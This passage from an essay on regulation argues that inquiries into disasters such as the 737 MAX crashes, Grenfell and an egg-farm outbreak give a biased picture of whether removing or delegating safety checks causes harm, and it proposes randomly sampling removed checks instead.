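Inquiries examine disasters, so we cannot use these cases to estimate how often removing or delegating a check leads to one. Suppose regulators delegate 1,000 safety reviews and do 1,000 similar ones themselves, and two products from each group later cause a disaster. Investigators of the two disasters in the delegated group will find that a regulator delegated the review and will probably criticise that decision, even though the disaster rate was the same in both groups. To see that the rates were equal, they would need records of all 2,000 reviews, including the 1,996 that nobody had a reason to investigate.

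It would be wrong to judge the whole aviation safety system by its worst result, the MAX crashes. In his letter introducing the MAX review, the panel's chairman, Christopher Hart, noted that airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. US airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years, and the FAA was delegating work to manufacturers during that time. This record does not prove that delegation is safe, since many of the aircraft in use were older designs with long service histories.

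Removing a check leaves much less evidence when it does no harm. There was no public inquiry into the American intensive care unit that stopped most of its double checks on medicines, because errors and harm did not appear to increase. We know about the change only because the staff chose to study it. Governments have probably dropped many checks with equally little effect and without anyone reporting on the results.

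Hindsight adds to the problem. Investigators know which document mattered, while an FAA engineer in 2016 had many documents and no reason to pick out the ones on MCAS. The egg farm's positive test also looks more alarming now than it did then. Of the 387 submissions the USDA laboratory received between July 2010 and September 2011, 320 tested positive. Even if the FDA had received every result, it would still have had to decide which farms to visit first.

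Disasters also have several causes, and investigators can seldom determine how much each one contributed. A second sensor could have prevented the MAX crashes even if the same people had reviewed the documents. Less combustible panels would have slowed the fire at Grenfell whatever the guidance allowed. Investigators can show that a check was missing and that it might have worked, which helps find weak points but does not measure how many lives the check would save in an average year.

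A fairer sample would start with the checks instead of the accidents. A government could list every safety check it removed or delegated in a given year, choose 50 at random and send investigators to look for harm, near misses and savings. Some of the checks would turn out to have been useless. The investigators should also examine 50 similar checks that stayed in place, since products that regulators still check can fail too.
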